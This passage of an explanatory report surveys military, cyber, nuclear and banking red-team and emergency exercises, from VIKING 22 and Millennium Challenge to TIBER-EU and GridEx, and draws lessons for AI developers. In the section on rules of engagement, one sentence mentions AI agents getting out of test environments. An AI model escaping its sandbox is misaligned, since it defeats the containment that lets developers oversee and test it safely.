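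Preparation for VIKING 22 began in October 2019, and the exercise ran from 28 March to 7 April 2022. The organisers had planned for 2,500 people, but the pandemic and the war in Ukraine reduced attendance to about 2,000. The Swedish Defence University's *The biggest challenge is the information flow* (2022) reports that Ukraine had helped with the planning and then had to withdraw. Several humanitarian organisations cancelled at the last minute to deal with the real crisis. Planners of any exercise for emergency workers run this risk, because a real emergency first calls away the people they most want to take part.

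A series also lets evaluators check whether the organisers acted on earlier advice. For VIKING 22, a team of 22 civilian and military experts from ten countries reviewed the recommendations from 2018. The organisers had written a new scenario and agreed on responsibilities with the host countries, both with good results. They had also tried to involve more partners early, with less success. They had not created a recommended separate channel through which exercise control could reach the players at every site, which made it harder to tell players what was going on when technical problems occurred in 2022.

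About 850 people answered each of two surveys. In the survey at the start of the exercise, 74% rated their own preparedness as good or better, 71% gave that rating to the usefulness of the preparatory staff training, and 78% gave it to the content of the online learning portal. These ratings are hard to reconcile with the written comments, in which many participants complained about missing orders and procedures. One asked of the preparatory training, "Who is training whom?" Both the players and the experienced observers who coached them judged the players' knowledge of staff work to be only moderate. Many participants evidently felt better prepared than their knowledge of the job justified, and a survey at the start can't measure what they learned later.

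The evaluators advised making friction between civilians and the military more challenging in the next exercise, with harder decisions and realistic obstacles to sharing information, such as the barrier between people who may read classified material and those who may not. Although the partners had more than two years to plan the game, the evaluators thought it relied too heavily on scripted injects and gave players too few chances to try their own tactics.

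Partners may also be tempted to go easy on one another. Planners who want everybody to return for the next exercise may avoid scenes that embarrass one organisation or set two of them against each other. In an AI exercise, a harder inject might have the developer ask for a list of affected hospitals and the supplier's lawyer refuse to provide it. This would be uncomfortable for both companies, but they would learn what they need to settle before a real incident.

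Part of the difficulty in 2022 was that fewer civilians were there to create the friction. In 2018 the Folke Bernadotte Academy, the Swedish government's agency for peace, security and development, had planned and run the exercise with the armed forces and the Defence University. It had also supplied the deputy exercise director, according to its *More from Viking 18*. The academy then left the partnership. According to the Swedish Armed Forces, this left the 2022 exercise without a civilian director and led other civilian organisations to participate less. Those organisations also showed limited commitment to the workshops where planners wrote the injects. The evaluators recommended putting a respected civilian organisation in charge of outreach within the core planning team.

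It is unclear whether the series has continued. No VIKING appears in the Swedish Armed Forces' *Övningar*, an online list of exercises updated on 8 September 2026, but the list mostly covers 2026 and may be incomplete. If there has been no VIKING since 2022, the gap is already the longest in the series' history. The *VIKING 22 Exercise Final Report*, which evaluators wrote partly to guide the next event, warned that knowledge would be lost unless the planning team passed it on before disbanding. A long gap makes that loss more likely.

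### The group nobody had to consult

Months of joint preparation do not guarantee that the military will listen to its civilian partners. In 2006 the US Army's Unified Quest war game tested a Multinational Interagency Group, a team from six countries made up of military liaison officers, civilian officials, and specialists in development and humanitarian work. The group was supposed to give the commander of a fictional coalition coordinated civilian advice, and its members could ask their organisations at home for information. Kao joined the group as an observer for one of the game's sponsors and describes it in *Transforming Crisis*.

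The main scenario gave the officers many reasons to use the interagency group. They had to support a fragile new government, search for a missing nuclear weapon and fight an insurgency, while people fled their homes and earthquakes added to the damage. The red team received millions of dollars of game money to disrupt elections and spread propaganda. Under pressure, however, the officers split into their usual staff sections and made their own plans. The interagency group was outside the military hierarchy and had no other teams to coordinate with, so its members networked mainly with one another.

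Military and civilian participants had attended workshops together months in advance, so lack of preparation does not explain this failure. The organisers had fixed the roles and organisation charts before the exercise began, and the workshops may therefore have made the problem worse by getting everyone used to an arrangement in which the commander could do without the group. One of the game's stated objectives was to promote the army as the centrepiece of land campaigns, which gave army officers little encouragement to share the planning.

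Kao describes one event as one participant saw it. He acknowledges research by Olof Ekman, who found that mixed civilian and military staffs need not fall apart if they share objectives and values, but Kao thinks agreeing on those is the hard part. Common Effort's partners worked on them for ten months, wrote their own objectives into the scenario and took turns as chair. That probably helped, although the two exercises differed in many other ways.

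Based on Kao's account, an AI developer that plans to seat a health agency adviser in its crisis room might also ask whether the person in charge must hear from the adviser before suspending a model that hospitals use.

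## What have shared red-team exercises looked like?

The attackers in a shared red-team exercise choose many of their own moves, so the outcome should not be decided in advance. Beforehand, the organisers write rules of engagement that set out what the red team may attack, which methods it may use and when it has to stop or ask permission. The defenders are the blue team, and exercise control is often called the white cell or white team.

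The *CDX Red Cell Rules of Engagement* (2016), from a cyber defence exercise run by the US National Security Agency, set detailed limits on the attackers. They could not touch the scoring software, and they needed the white cell's agreement before attacking a machine where it was missing. Such limits matter more when attackers could reach real systems, as AI developers have found when their agents got out of test environments.

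The rules also limit what an exercise can reveal. Tighter rules make a test safer and easier to run, but less like a real attack, where the attacker hasn't agreed to any rules. Organisers have balanced safety and ease against realism very differently in exercises involving military networks, a simulated war, nuclear power plants and banks.

### Eligible Receiver 97

In June 1997 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff ran an exercise to test how the Defense Department and other federal agencies would handle a sudden crisis. A red team from the National Security Agency played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to make the United States change its policies. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) reconstructs three parts of the exercise from declassified documents and an earlier history by Fred Kaplan. The red team targeted power grids and emergency phone lines in eight American cities, then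 the military's telephone, fax and computer networks, first at Pacific Command and later at the Pentagon. The third part consisted of physical attacks, including a hijacked ship and hostages at satellite tracking stations.

The red team actually broke into Defense Department networks, but the attacks on power systems appear in a planning order as part of the fictional story. The exercise is therefore much better evidence about the military's defences than about those of power companies.

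Briefing slides in the National Security Archive's *Eligible Receiver 97-1* list no-notice crisis planning among the objectives, so the officers who had to respond were meant to start without preparation. They soon learned it was an exercise, because the order that activated their round-the-clock crisis team named it.

The attackers worked with off-the-shelf equipment and tools commonly available on the internet. Keith Abernethy, who chose the red team's targets, said afterwards that the defenders were on the run by the third day and that his team had used only about 30% of what it could have. He was not a neutral judge, but the restraint makes the result more convincing, because if attackers succeed with ordinary tools, better-equipped ones probably would too. If they had failed, the exercise would have shown little about how the networks would stand up to a stronger enemy.

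The break-ins significantly affected the military's ability to command its forces. They also exposed a legal problem. Major General Byron wrote in an *Observation Report* on the exercise that it was hard to tell one or more crimes from a concerted attack on the country. The police would handle crimes and the armed forces would handle an attack, so it was unclear who should respond until somebody decided which it was.

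Repairs to the networks began quickly. According to the slides, the red team's agency had already passed 80% of its list of vulnerabilities to the agency that ran the networks and expected to finish compiling the rest by 1 August. Specialists visited the affected commands, and the planners intended to test the fixes in later exercises. The larger faults took longer to fix. A few months afterwards, real intruders entered Defense Department systems in an incident known as Solar Sunrise. According to a briefing on that incident, also in the National Security Archive, it confirmed Eligible Receiver's findings. The department still had unresolved legal questions, no effective warning system and inadequate tools for detecting intruders, although it had known about these weaknesses since the exercise.

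In December 1998 the department set up its first joint command for defending computer networks, a forerunner of US Cyber Command. Martelle says the exercise led directly to it. The real intrusion must have helped too, since by his account both events showed that the existing arrangements were inadequate.

Few outsiders could learn from the exercise because its records stayed classified. More than 20 years later, the head of the red team, Michael Sare, was still campaigning for their release with Abernethy, who had hoped to use the exercise as a case study for the general public.

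### Millennium Challenge 2002

US Joint Forces Command, which developed new ways of fighting for the armed services, ran the Millennium Challenge war game from 24 July to 15 August 2002 on the orders of Congress. The game cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members, some in live manoeuvres and others in computer simulations. According to the command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, it assessed "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning quickly with the help of superior information.

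*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), based on interviews with senior officials from both sides, describes an exercise set in 2007 in which a blue team of 350 people faced a red team of 90 under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, had personally chosen Van Riper and announced beforehand that the red team could win.

The blue side sent an ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. Van Riper, who led the red side, concluded that an attack was coming and struck first. Within minutes, his forces had sunk 19 American ships in the simulation, including an aircraft carrier. Kernan ordered the controllers to refloat them.

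He had practical reasons, as paratroopers and Marines were waiting to carry out a live landing and the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. In a press briefing that September, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), he also argued that the fleet had been unfairly exposed. The real ships had to stay in permitted training lanes near the coast, and the computer had moved the simulated ships there too. The navy would normally have fought from beyond the horizon. Staff had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences, which had been firing at civilian traffic.

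Van Riper gave his version in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a report he finished three days before the exercise ended and which is now in the National Security Archive. It partly answers Kernan. After it emerged that the simulated ships could not shoot down missiles launched from aircraft, a retired naval officer recalculated the losses without those hits and found that only one fewer ship would have sunk. His recalculation does not address the fleet's position near the shore, so Kernan's objection still partly stands. But the controllers' own figure was no better as a measure of the battle. They counted four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship, and Van Riper writes that they got this number by working out the fewest ships the blue side needed to carry on.

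Many of the other restrictions had ordinary explanations. The controllers refused to let the red team shoot down a transport plane because the computer that processed the deployment schedule had too little memory to change it. They also barred the team from starting significant attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. because there weren't enough staff for a full night shift, and then altered the night rules twice. Zenko describes the night-time restriction as applying to both sides, but under the last version that Van Riper quotes, only blue troops could start a fight on land.

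From 29 July the exercise director gave instructions for the red forces directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. The controllers wanted air defences arranged so that the landing could go ahead, and they later told the red team to script the surrender of troops on two islands. They also refused to let the team use chemical weapons. Kernan said that a real commander would have waited for the contamination to clear or landed somewhere else, and that the exercise had neither the time nor the training areas for that. Van Riper stepped down as red commander after six days and stayed on as an adviser.

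Part of the quarrel was about who knew when aircraft and ships would be available. Some participants, called "trusted agents", had this information. According to Kernan, Van Riper did not want it, since a real enemy commander would not have had it. Not knowing made his decisions more realistic, but it also led him to keep planning attacks that did not fit the timetable.

Kernan insisted that Millennium Challenge was an experiment. Nextgov (2002) reported that General Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, made the same distinction, saying that organisers may adjust an experiment to see what happens, whereas an exercise allows freer play between two teams. This is a good defence of some of the results. For example, the blue commander used a new communications system to work from an aircraft with more than 400 planners and commanders, and was out of contact for only about 15 minutes.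 That finding hardly depends on whether the enemy was free to win. But the defence fails for the claim that a new way of fighting would defeat the enemy, because an experiment cannot support a theory if the controllers rule out the result that would count against it.

The command's own final report, made public only years later, largely settled the factual question. In a passage Zenko quotes, the command admitted that free play was "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted". Even Van Riper accepted that the event might have been useful as training.

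After the exercise, Kernan told reporters that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward. B. B. Bell, the general whose fleet was sunk, became an advocate of red teams and estimates that he had at least 20 set up in later posts. Zenko thinks the exercise was valuable because it exposed the weakness of the ideas behind it. Anderson and Dilegge (2015) are more critical in *Six Rules for Wargaming*, and say that the command's credibility never recovered. They have used the exercise, in which Anderson was on the red team, to teach how not to run a wargame.

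### Locked Shields 2026

Locked Shields avoids much of this trouble because its organisers build the target themselves. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Estonia has run the exercise since 2010. More than 4,000 people from 41 nations took part in April 2026, according to CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026). Sixteen multinational teams, most of them working from their home countries, defended a fictional ally called Berylia for two days. The red team launched about 8,000 attacks on simulated power grids, mobile phone networks, satellites and, for the first time, an election system. The defenders also had to deal with legal questions and the press.

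Nobody actually loses electricity if a team fails, so the red team can do damage that no power company would tolerate. The event takes a lot of work to run, though. Tallinn University of Technology (2024) lists attackers, defenders, a green team for the infrastructure, a yellow team that tracks the overall situation, and a white team that handles the scenario, injects, scoring and legal matters.

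Companies fill several roles in NATO's Locked Shields exercise. More than 100 industry partners contributed in 2026, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, supplied computing infrastructure and sent specialists to help participants. The Latvian telecoms company LMT had seven employees among the defenders on the winning Latvia-Singapore team and two among the organisers, according to LMT's *Latvia-Singapore team claim top spot at NATO's Locked Shields 2026* (2026).

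The defenders know the dates and the general task but have to discover the attacks for themselves. A month earlier, 16 teams from universities, industry and defence had played an official preliminary run, which the University of Tartu (2026) reported winning together with the Estonian Defence League. Fairness matters more here than surprise, because if the attackers spent all their time on the weakest team, its score would be a poor measure of how it compared with the others. The defenders also have to follow rules of engagement. In 2022 the organisers graded teams on how well they protected their networks within those rules, according to the U.S. Army's *W.Va. Guard, DISA and academia team up to lead U.S. team* (2022), and the U.S. team finished 15th of 24.

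Competition can work against one of the exercise's purposes, getting countries to help one another. In 2024 the rival teams shared information anyway and formed what CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2024 demonstrated the real power of cooperative defence* (2024) calls a grand coalition. The following year the organisers redesigned the scoring to reward collaboration and resilience, according to CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025). This was sensible, because teams that want to win will neglect anything that doesn't earn points.

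The public findings are limited. The centre's director praised the 2026 teams' "strong capabilities" and said the task now was to turn the lessons into training, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026). The praise may be accurate, but other organisations can't use it to fix anything. Smeets and Achberger add that a military exercise ends and this one names a winner, whereas real cyber operations continue and never produce such a clear victory.

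Another limitation for a company is that the exercise does not test its own network. LMT's seven defenders presumably gained experience, but they were defending Berylia, so they did not return with a list of faults in LMT's network.

### Force-on-force at nuclear power plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests nuclear power plants' own guards on site. Private companies own most of these plants and either employ the guards or hire a contractor to supply them. The companies cannot refuse the test, because the NRC licenses their reactors. A 2005 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to evaluate each plant's security at least once every three years and to include a force-on-force exercise, in which a mock attacking force tries to get past the guards. Before the attacks of September 2001, a plant faced such an exercise only about once every eight years.

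The design basis threat, the NRC's description of the attack that a plant's guards must be able to defeat, sets the limits on the attackers. It covers such things as their numbers, weapons and training, and the details are secret. Some critics argue that it assumes too weak an enemy. The commission holds that private guards cannot be expected to fight off the forces of a hostile state, which is the government's job. A plant that passes has shown that it can defeat the attack described, but a larger force might still get through.

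Inspectors first use tabletop drills to examine the plant's defences and choose which attacks to try. The mock force then attacks a target set, a combination of equipment whose loss could damage the nuclear fuel and release radiation. Both sides carry weapons that fire laser signals or blanks instead of bullets, and controllers follow them around the site.

Nobody can safely surprise armed guards with a mock attack, so plant managers learn the date weeks ahead. They also have to keep a separate shift of guards with live ammunition on duty in case of a real attack during the exercise. This notice gives managers time to prepare. In 2003 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, reported that plants had used extra or better-trained guards in the earlier version of these exercises, so the results showed how well those plants could defend themselves at their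 best.

The US Energy Department holds similar exercises at its own nuclear sites, and its *Rule of Engagement* booklet illustrates the supervision they need. A controller can order an administrative hold, during which players may not discuss tactics or study the test area. A "dead" player must stop moving, stop communicating and lay down their weapon. Such rules prevent either side from gaining an advantage it would not have in a real fight.

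There was also a dispute over the attackers' independence. In 2004 the nuclear industry's trade association hired Wackenhut, a security company, to supply the mock force. Wackenhut also guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants, so its attackers would often be testing their own colleagues. The industry could reply that people who know nuclear security make capable attackers, and the NRC set standards for the force and watched its performance. Congress evidently still saw a danger, because the 2005 law requires the commission to reduce any conflict of interest that could influence the results.

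Scoring depends mainly on whether the attackers could have destroyed a complete target set. Reaching the fence or disabling only one pump in the set is not enough. Inspectors also ask why an attack succeeded, since a broken laser sensor or a controller's mistake can decide a mock battle. If the artificial conditions make the outcome impossible to judge, inspectors can treat it as indeterminate. They then rate how seriously any weaknesses they found affect security.

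A plant that fails does not automatically shut down, but it must put temporary protection in place before the inspectors leave, such as extra guards, and then make a lasting correction that the NRC can check. The commission sends Congress a classified and an unclassified report each year. The unclassified reports show few failures but do not identify the plants' weaknesses, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the good results to attribute to strong guards rather than to a limited, pre-announced attack.

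### How European banks replay an attack

The organisers of a mock attack on a bank's computers can keep it secret from the defenders because it doesn't endanger lives as a mock gunfight might. In 2018, the European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published a common method for such attacks, TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red Teaming), which each country could choose to adopt. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, made these threat-led tests compulsory for the financial firms that authorities select. These firms must normally be tested at least every three years, though an authority can change the interval. The central banks have since revised TIBER-EU to match the law.

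The test takes place on live systems that support important functions, such as payments. A small control team inside the bank hires the testers, manages the risks and keeps the test secret from the staff who defend the network. The team's leader needs enough authority to stop the test, and the other members are typically people who understand the systems at risk or who would hear about a serious incident early.

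Keeping the test secret can be awkward. An analyst who notices the intrusion and follows the bank's procedures may be about to call the police or shut down a payment system. The control team then has to prevent a false emergency while revealing as little as possible, and quickly find out whether the analyst has caught the hired attackers or real ones. Telling everyone about the test would avoid these problems, but the bank would learn only how its staff behave when they expect an attack.

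In the preparation phase, the control team and the authority agree on which functions to test. The authority assigns a test manager, who follows the work throughout and checks that it meets the requirements. An outside company then gathers threat intelligence, meaning evidence about who might attack the bank, what they would want and how such groups usually operate. The company turns this into several scenarios, which the red team uses to plan its attack. The plan therefore draws on what is known about real criminals and hostile states as well as the team's own favourite methods.

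The active attack lasts at least 12 weeks under the DORA rules. Real intruders may take months, and a longer test lets the red team work slowly enough to avoid attention. The test is still shorter than some real campaigns, so if the attackers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a login they have failed to obtain, so that they can test the next layer of defence. The testers record the help they received. Like refloating a sunk fleet in a war game, this interferes with free play, but the report can still state that the outer defences held and then describe what happened when the attackers got past them with help.

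After the attack ends, the control team tells the defenders about it. The red team writes a report on what it did, and the blue team reviews its records and writes its own. The two teams then meet to replay the attack step by step. The attackers say when they used a particular account, for example, and the defenders look up what they saw at that time. They may find that they received no alert, in which case the bank would need a new detection tool, or that a tired analyst closed the alert as a false alarm, in which case it would probably need better staffing or training. Neither team could have told which had happened from its own report alone. The teams also try out variations together, which practitioners call purple teaming because it mixes red and blue.

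The bank writes a plan for fixing the weaknesses. The authority attests that the test met the requirements, without passing or failing the bank, and this lets authorities in other EU countries accept the test without demanding a repeat. The detailed findings stay confidential because criminals could use them, so the bank's customers cannot check whether it has carried out the plan.

The test can extend to a bank's suppliers. DORA allows several financial firms to test a shared technology provider together if separate tests might disrupt its other customers. An AI developer whose model supports an important banking function could therefore be included in such a test.

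The idea has spread beyond Europe. The Saudi central bank, SAMA, requires the leader of a bank's white team to show SAMA's team that any traces left by the red team have been removed or reset. A leftover trace could create a weakness, or a later investigator could mistake it for a new break-in.

### How free should the attackers be?

Controllers have good reasons to interfere. They protect people at nuclear plants and customers' money at banks, and they keep the contest fair in Locked Shields. The timetable seriously constrained Millennium Challenge, since thousands of troops could not wait while the two sides replayed the opening battle. Each restriction removes something a real enemy might do, as critics say, but some damage the results much more than others.

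Attackers can still win when a rule limits their methods. The mock force at a nuclear plant, for example, can win without real explosives. But once controllers decide that the defenders must win, as they did in Millennium Challenge, the exercise can no longer show whether the defence works. The timing of a rule also matters. Everyone can allow for a ban on night attacks when judging the result if the red team agrees to it before the start. If controllers introduce the ban after a successful night attack, they will seem to be protecting the defenders, even if the real reason is a staff shortage.

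The outcome of an exercise depends heavily on who can stop the attack and what that person stands to lose. Joint Forces Command had promoted the concepts it was testing and also controlled the exercise. A bank's control team has a similar temptation to step in, since its members may have built the defences that are about to fail, but the authority's test manager is watching and can withhold the attestation. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) propose in *AI Integrity* that teams from US intelligence agencies test the security of AI infrastructure. If the US government adopted the proposal, the same question would arise, and a developer would reasonably insist on being able to halt an attack that threatened its customers. The agencies could accept that, provided the final report states how far the red team had got and who told it to stop.

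## How have companies and public authorities rehearsed emergencies together?

US nuclear plants have to rehearse their response to a radiation leak as well as an armed attack. In a leak, the company that runs the reactor can recommend an evacuation, but state or local officials have to order it, and the county has to find buses for people without cars. Two federal agencies therefore grade the leak rehearsal, with the NRC assessing the company and FEMA assessing the state and local authorities. The electricity industry's GridEx and CISA's Cyber Storm bring together far more organisations, but participation is voluntary and nobody is graded.

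### Graded exercises around nuclear plants

The system dates from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, when state officials received conflicting advice about whether to evacuate. Afterwards, the NRC made emergency exercises a condition of running a reactor, and President Carter assigned FEMA to oversee preparations outside the plants.

Each nuclear plant holds an evaluated exercise every two years with the authorities responsible for the area within about ten miles, where people might have to leave or take shelter. The reactor crew works in a training simulator that copies the control room. As the fictional readings get worse, the crew must decide which of four levels of emergency to declare. Once the readings cross a threshold, the crew has 15 minutes to declare the emergency and another 15 to notify the state and local authorities. The company then recommends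 how to protect the public, and the officials decide.

Outside the plant, monitoring teams drive to real locations and take measurements, and a controller tells them what their instruments would have shown in a real emergency. Residents do not evacuate, and a bus driver may either drive the evacuation route without passengers or explain it to an evaluator. The exercise can therefore confirm that the driver knows the route, but not that the road would be clear in a real evacuation.

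The company's planners write the scenario and send it to the NRC at least 60 days in advance. The state and local authorities agree with FEMA on what they will demonstrate and what they will only simulate. FEMA's regional offices work on the programme all year and chair committees of federal agencies that review the emergency plans. These offices remain in place between exercises and keep a record of what went wrong in the last one, though the scenario changes each time.

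FEMA's evaluators assess six areas: managing the emergency, deciding how to protect people, carrying out those decisions, measuring radiation, informing the public, and support services such as reception centres. Each area has detailed criteria, such as whether officials alert the public promptly after making a decision. The authorities must cover every criterion over an eight-year cycle, but don't have to cover them all in one exercise.

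The most serious result is a Level 1 finding, a failure that could lead FEMA to conclude that the authorities can't adequately protect the public. A county that broadcast the wrong evacuation zones could expect one. A Level 2 finding is a failure that would not endanger the public by itself. A monitoring team that skipped a routine equipment check would more likely receive this. FEMA records faults in the written plan separately, as plan issues.

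The authorities have 120 days to correct a Level 1 finding and demonstrate the correction, usually in a smaller remedial exercise. A Level 2 finding can normally wait until the next full exercise. Evaluators sometimes let a team try again on the same day after brief instruction. This is sensible for a simple mistake, but it doesn't show whether the team will remember the lesson two years later.

The NRC can enforce all this through the plant's licence. If it decides that preparations no longer give reasonable assurance that the public would be protected, and the problem isn't fixed within four months, it considers whether to shut the reactor down. The company has a strong reason to help pay for the county's training, because a mistake by the county could cost the company its income.

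Inspectors watch the company's part of the exercise and then check whether its own review identifies the weaknesses they saw. The NRC generally does not penalise a company for a weakness that it finds and corrects itself, but it can issue a finding if the company misses one. A company is therefore better off admitting a mistake the inspectors have noticed than hiding it. The NRC has also counted how often crews get their declarations, notifications and recommendations right and on time, in drills as well as exercises. A success rate below 90% over two years leads to extra inspections.

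When exercises are graded, people can learn to pass them rather than to handle a real emergency. For years, nearly every scenario ended with a large release of radiation, so experienced players could prepare for the release before anything in the scenario suggested it. In 2011 the NRC changed its rules to require more variety over the eight-year cycle. Some scenarios now involve an attack on the plant, some escalate very quickly, and some release little or no radiation, so a crew that recommends an evacuation out of habit can be wrong.

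In 2003, James Lee Witt, a former director of FEMA, reviewed emergency preparations around the Indian Point nuclear plant for New York State. He concluded that the plans focused on complying with the regulations instead of protecting people from radiation, and that the exercises were of limited use in finding faults. FEMA nevertheless judged the preparations adequate that summer. Both judgments could be right, because FEMA was applying the existing criteria and Witt was questioning whether they were good enough.

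At Shoreham, a new nuclear plant on Long Island, the local authorities refused to take part. Suffolk County had decided that nobody could evacuate the area safely, and the governor supported it. In an exercise in February 1986, the power company's employees carried out the emergency plan while other people simulated the missing officials. The county had passed a law making it a crime to impersonate its officials in such a test, but a federal court blocked it. FEMA's regional director, Frank Petrone, believed that the exercise could not give reasonable assurance unless the state and the county took part. He resigned after his superiors asked him to remove that statement from the report.

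The NRC licensed Shoreham in 1989, but the company had already agreed with the state to close it, and the plant never operated commercially. The simulated officials allowed the exercise to go ahead, but they couldn't show what the real ones would do in an emergency. An actor playing the hospital supplier couldn't show what the real supplier would do either.

Some of these rules may soon change because a May 2025 executive order required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and issue final rules within about 18 months.

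### GridEx: one scenario, hundreds of local versions

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's main power grids, has held an exercise called GridEx every two years since 2011. Its Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), which warns utilities about threats, organises the exercise and writes the core scenario and main planning materials. Planners at each utility then adapt these to their own equipment and procedures, so the same simulated attack may disable a substation at one utility and the phones at another.

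E-ISAC employs a permanent programme manager, Jesse Sythe, who plans GridEx and follows up its recommendations. According to Gate 15 (2026), a security consultancy that interviewed him, he had previously coordinated five editions of the exercise at a utility's control centre in Connecticut. He therefore knows how to adapt the central script for local operators.

The planning calendar that PJM (2025) prepared for its members shows the work involved in preparing an exercise. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. Its planners first met with state agencies and the companies that own power lines and plants on 29 May 2025, nearly six months before the exercise, and then held monthly meetings. The companies had to submit their injects by 5 September, and nobody could change them after 30 September. PJM scheduled a snapshot for its simulation at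 6 a.m. on 4 September, presumably so that everyone's simulated grid would start from the same conditions.

Two weeks before the exercise, PJM set aside two hours to test the phones. This prevents a wrong number from wasting hundreds of people's time, but it also removes a fault that might have helped a real attacker. To account for this, the organisers could record how many numbers failed and report the result as a finding.

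PJM also offered grid operators up to about 16 hours of continuing-education credit if they took part in all the activities and had no other duties at the time. Operators need these credits to stay certified, so the exercise also gives a utility's staff training they are required to have.

The latest edition, GridEx VIII, took place on 18 and 19 November 2025, with a separate tabletop exercise the next day. More than 370 organisations took part, 48% more than in 2023, according to APPA (2025), the association of publicly owned utilities. That was still below the 2017 figure of 450 organisations and more than 6,500 people, reported in Daily Energy Insider's *Utilities to practice crisis response, address gaps in cybersecurity planning during GridEx*. Headcounts are even harder to compare, since NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience* reported over 15,000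 people from only about 250 organisations in 2023.

Much of the latest increase came from small and medium utilities, whose participation rose by 70% after E-ISAC made it easier for them to join. According to *GridEx VIII*, from MRO, the Midwest's regional reliability organisation, utilities without enough staff for a large exercise could use smaller GridEx materials, including a "GridEx-in-a-Box" and a ready-made tabletop, with short lists of events that a utility could adapt. NRECA's *Co-op Participation More Than Doubles in Latest GridEx Cybersecurity Drill* reports that 77 electric cooperatives took part, compared with 35 that registered in 2023. The United States has about 900 such cooperatives, so more than nine in ten did not take part, and those that lack the staff to join may also be the least prepared for an attack.

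The tabletop exercise on the third day is for executives and senior officials. The local teams deal with damaged equipment and false data, while the executives discuss questions that control-room staff can't settle, such as which customers should get power first or what help the government can give. This way, the executives don't have to sit through two days of technical work, but they only learn about the delays and misunderstandings their staff have just had if somebody tells them.

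Communication has been a problem in several editions. HSToday reported that information sharing between organisations was "severely strained" in the 2021 exercise, and that participants found this could practically stop them from restoring the grid. In 2023 the executives again asked for better ways to keep voice and data links working, and for better coordination between governments and industry. That year's survey also found less coordination with water companies than the organisers had expected. According to WaterISAC, the water industry's counterpart to E-ISAC, respondents had trouble coordinating with other organisations, both inside and outside the electricity industry.

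Utilities may still have improved between the 2021 and 2023 exercises. Each scenario strains communications in a different way, and E-ISAC tries to make the exercise hard enough to cause failures. But the public findings do not show whether the same utilities struggled both times, so outsiders can't tell a repeated failure from a new one.

NERC published its lessons from the GridEx VIII exercise on 2 March 2026. In one scenario, drones attacked a transformer station and the switchyard of a nuclear plant, where the plant connects to the grid. Participants complained that government agencies gave them differing guidance on which laws applied and which detection equipment they could use. Federal rules treat drones much like other aircraft, so a utility that shoots one down may be breaking the law. NERC's spokeswoman told Utility Dive that utilities could act only once a drone was on the ground,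 "which is often too late."

NERC's main recommendation on drones was that the US and Canadian governments work with industry to identify technology that utilities may legally use, and make clear what support is available. Utilities could not have solved this problem through practice, because only governments can change the law. Between the exercise and the report, Congress passed a defence bill that gave state and local police a way to act against dangerous drones. An executive at a company that sells airspace security told Utility Dive that the bill should make cooperation with local authorities more practical. Utilities still want permission to stop drones themselves.

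### Cyber Storm

Cyber Storm covers a much wider range of industries. Congress required the series, and the Department of Homeland Security held the first exercise in 2006 with 500 participants. CISA, part of the same department, now runs it roughly every two years. More than 2,000 people took part in March 2022, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII After Action Report* (2023), and more than 2,200 in April 2024. The 2024 participants came from nine countries and about 300 organisations, including 35 federal bodies and 11 states, according to CISA's *Prepared Together*.

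The 2024 exercise, Cyber Storm IX, is the latest with a published after-action report. In an entirely simulated attack, hackers broke into networks like those of food and agriculture companies. Deliveries from factories to shops slowed, supermarkets could not process payments, and news reports added to the confusion. The players had to regain control of their systems, deal with a leak of sensitive data and decide what to tell the public.

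Under FEMA's definitions, Cyber Storm is closer to a functional exercise than a full-scale one, although CISA's announcement of the next edition, reprinted in HSToday's *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises*, calls the series "full-scale". Players can find out how long it takes to reach a supplier's security team, but not whether their backups work.

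About 100 planners from government and industry gathered at CISA's headquarters to run a three-day exercise. CISA provides the lasting organisation and the main scenario, and planners from the participating organisations make the scenario believable for their own players. A supermarket's planner would know, for instance, that shop managers hear about a payment failure before the computer department does. The planner can send the first inject (a scripted event) to a shop manager and see whether the warning reaches the computer department.

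The attack on cloud services was a particularly useful part of the scenario because a company that rents computers and storage from a cloud provider shares responsibility for security with it. The provider normally protects the buildings and underlying machines, and the customer protects its own accounts, settings and data, but the exact division depends on the service and the contract. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024) puts cloud security first among its findings. An AI developer would have to settle a similar division of responsibility with customers who run its model through another company's cloud.

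The evidence that Cyber Storm improves security is weaker. In the announcement, CISA cites a state official who said the exercise had improved the agency's posture "tenfold", but does not explain how anyone measured this. CISA also says that many participants meet for the first time the people they would work with in a crisis. These introductions are valuable, and new people will naturally join, but if the same organisations still needed introducing after 20 years, that would suggest the contacts were not lasting. The reports list the organisations that took part, so readers can check which ones returned, but not whether they sent the same staff.

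CISA planned Cyber Storm X for autumn 2026, with 2,000 owners and operators of critical infrastructure. In its announcement, CISA mentioned "AI risks" among the threats facing the country but did not say whether any AI developer would take part. CISA's 2024 tabletop exercises with AI companies were a separate, much smaller series.

### Who has to take part, and who checks the repairs?

The three programmes differ most in what happens after an exercise goes badly.

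| | Nuclear emergency exercises | GridEx | Cyber Storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participation** | A condition of the plant's licence | Voluntary | Voluntary for companies, although Congress requires the series |
| **Public record** | Reports that identify which authority failed which criterion | A report with general lessons and recommendations | A report with general findings and a list of participants |
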